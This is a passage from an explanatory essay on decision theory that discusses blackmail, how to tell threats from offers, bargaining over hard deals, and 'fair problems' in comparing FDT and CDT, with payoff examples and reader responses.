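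These results assume that each side can read the other's commitment in full. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that get only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, players could sustain more cooperation when they could see more of each other's programs. They also prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other side noticing, programs can sustain only the Nash equilibria of the original game, setting aside random choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

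But secrecy doesn't settle the 10/100 game. Suppose the blackmailer decides whether to threaten at the same moment as his target decides how she would respond. "He threatens and she pays" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is "he leaves her alone and she would refuse". Both remain equilibrium outcomes whether the players can read everything about each other or nothing.

### What should she refuse?

A target who decides to commit still has to specify what she will refuse. "Never give in to threats" is no clearer than the word "threat", and if she interprets the word too broadly, she will turn down ordinary bargains.

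The forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* starts by defining blackmail relative to a default, meaning what would have happened if the other party had done nothing special. A blackmailer leaves his target with two options that are both worse for her than the default, one of which is better for him. In a trade, what he offers is better for her than the default. By this definition, the blackmailer in the 10/100 game is making a threat, because his target would have lost nothing if he had left her alone. A baker who sells her a $3 loaf is not making a threat, because without him she would have no bread.

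The post then questions its own definition, because by the time she has to answer, the default is no longer possible and the payoffs don't show which outcome was the default. If blowing up her car were the default, leaving it intact would be "a charitable gift". The post suggests that "blackmail" may be just our name for demands we instinctively want to resist, in which case calling a demand blackmail hides the problem without solving it.

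One reader gave the example of a man who will rescue a drowning child only if someone pays him $1,000. If the default is that he does nothing, he is offering a trade, but most people would call it extortion because they think he ought to save the child for free. During a firefighters' strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of extortion because they disagree about what each side owes the other. A definition of extortion that relies on what people ought to do can't settle such disputes.

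Another reader proposed that the default is what the other party would do if he thought she didn't respond to incentives at all. The blackmailer in the 10/100 game would leave her alone in that case, so he is making a threat. The man at the pond is making one only if he would save the child in that case. The reader saw that this gives people a reason to make themselves cruel, because someone who would enjoy carrying out the harm anyway can present his threat as an offer. She could refuse people who became cruel for that purpose, but she would then have to know their history as well as their desires.

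Another test has a similar weakness. It counts an action as a threat if it would be pointless for the other party unless it changed her behaviour, and if she would prefer him to be unable to do it. The test does not class the baker's offer as a threat, because she is glad he can bake. But suppose a man buys the last ticket to a concert for $50, with no wish to go, and offers it to her for $80. He would not have bought it unless he expected her to pay, and without him she could have had it for $50. The test classes him with blackmailers, though many people would call this ordinary business. If she starts from the moment when he already has the ticket, he is offering her something she lacks, so the verdict depends on the point from which she judges, as an ideal precommitment does.

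When she faces a hard bargain, she has to decide what to compare the offer with. Suppose a drug costs its seller $10 and is worth $1,000 to her, and the seller has committed to accepting no less than $990. Suppose also that a loaf costs the baker $1 and is worth $5 to her.

| | She accepts | They never deal | They split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker asks for $3 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
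| The seller asks for $990 | $10 | $0 | $495 |
| The other player writes 9 in the game of dividing ten | $1 | $0 | $5 |

If she compares each offer with never dealing, she should accept all three. The seller, or anyone else who knows her rule, can then take almost everything. If she compares them with an equal split, she should accept only the loaf. She would give up $10 or $1 when the other person won't improve the offer, hoping that others will foresee her refusal and offer more. But she needs a standard of fairness to do this, and two people with different standards can end up with nothing, as the pair dividing $100 did.

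Readers of the post also suggest that she should want a threatener to pick someone else and a trader to pick her. This explains why refusing threats is useful, since it sends the threatener elsewhere. The suggestion gives a mixed answer about the drug seller, because she wants him to come to her, but without his commitment.

### Fair problems

No decision rule can do best in every possible problem, because somebody could always set up a problem in which its followers do badly. An eccentric might fine everyone who follows FDT, for example, or everyone who follows CDT.

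Yudkowsky and Soares reply by restricting their claims to fair problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do or would do, not on how they decide. They say FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that an agent who follows it would not want to replace it with another theory. In their example, a blackmail target who already has the letter does not want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because she believes that if her procedure worked like that, she would receive more such letters.

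One way to define "fair" more exactly is to require that two agents get the same outcome if they would act alike in every situation the problem could put them in. The eccentrics' fines fail this test. So does a game against Tennenholtz's program, which defects against anyone whose text differs from its own, even if they would act the same way. A game against Oesterheld's program passes, because it responds only to what its opponent does.

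The restriction rules out the eccentrics but doesn't prevent the commitment race. Suppose some blackmailers commit only against targets who would pay, while other, stubborn ones committed long ago to threatening everybody. Both kinds are fair by this test, since neither cares how a target reasons. A target who can't tell them apart should refuse only while fewer than 10% of them are stubborn, much as she should with angry or badly informed blackmailers who threaten everybody.

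If she has a definite credence about that share, she can use V(π) to choose a policy. But the share depends on what other targets do. A stubborn blackmailer makes a profit if more than about 5% of his victims pay. If nearly everyone refuses, stubbornness is unprofitable, so few blackmailers adopt it and refusing remains the best policy. If most people pay, stubborn blackmailers become common, and a target who starts refusing alone loses 100 instead of 10.
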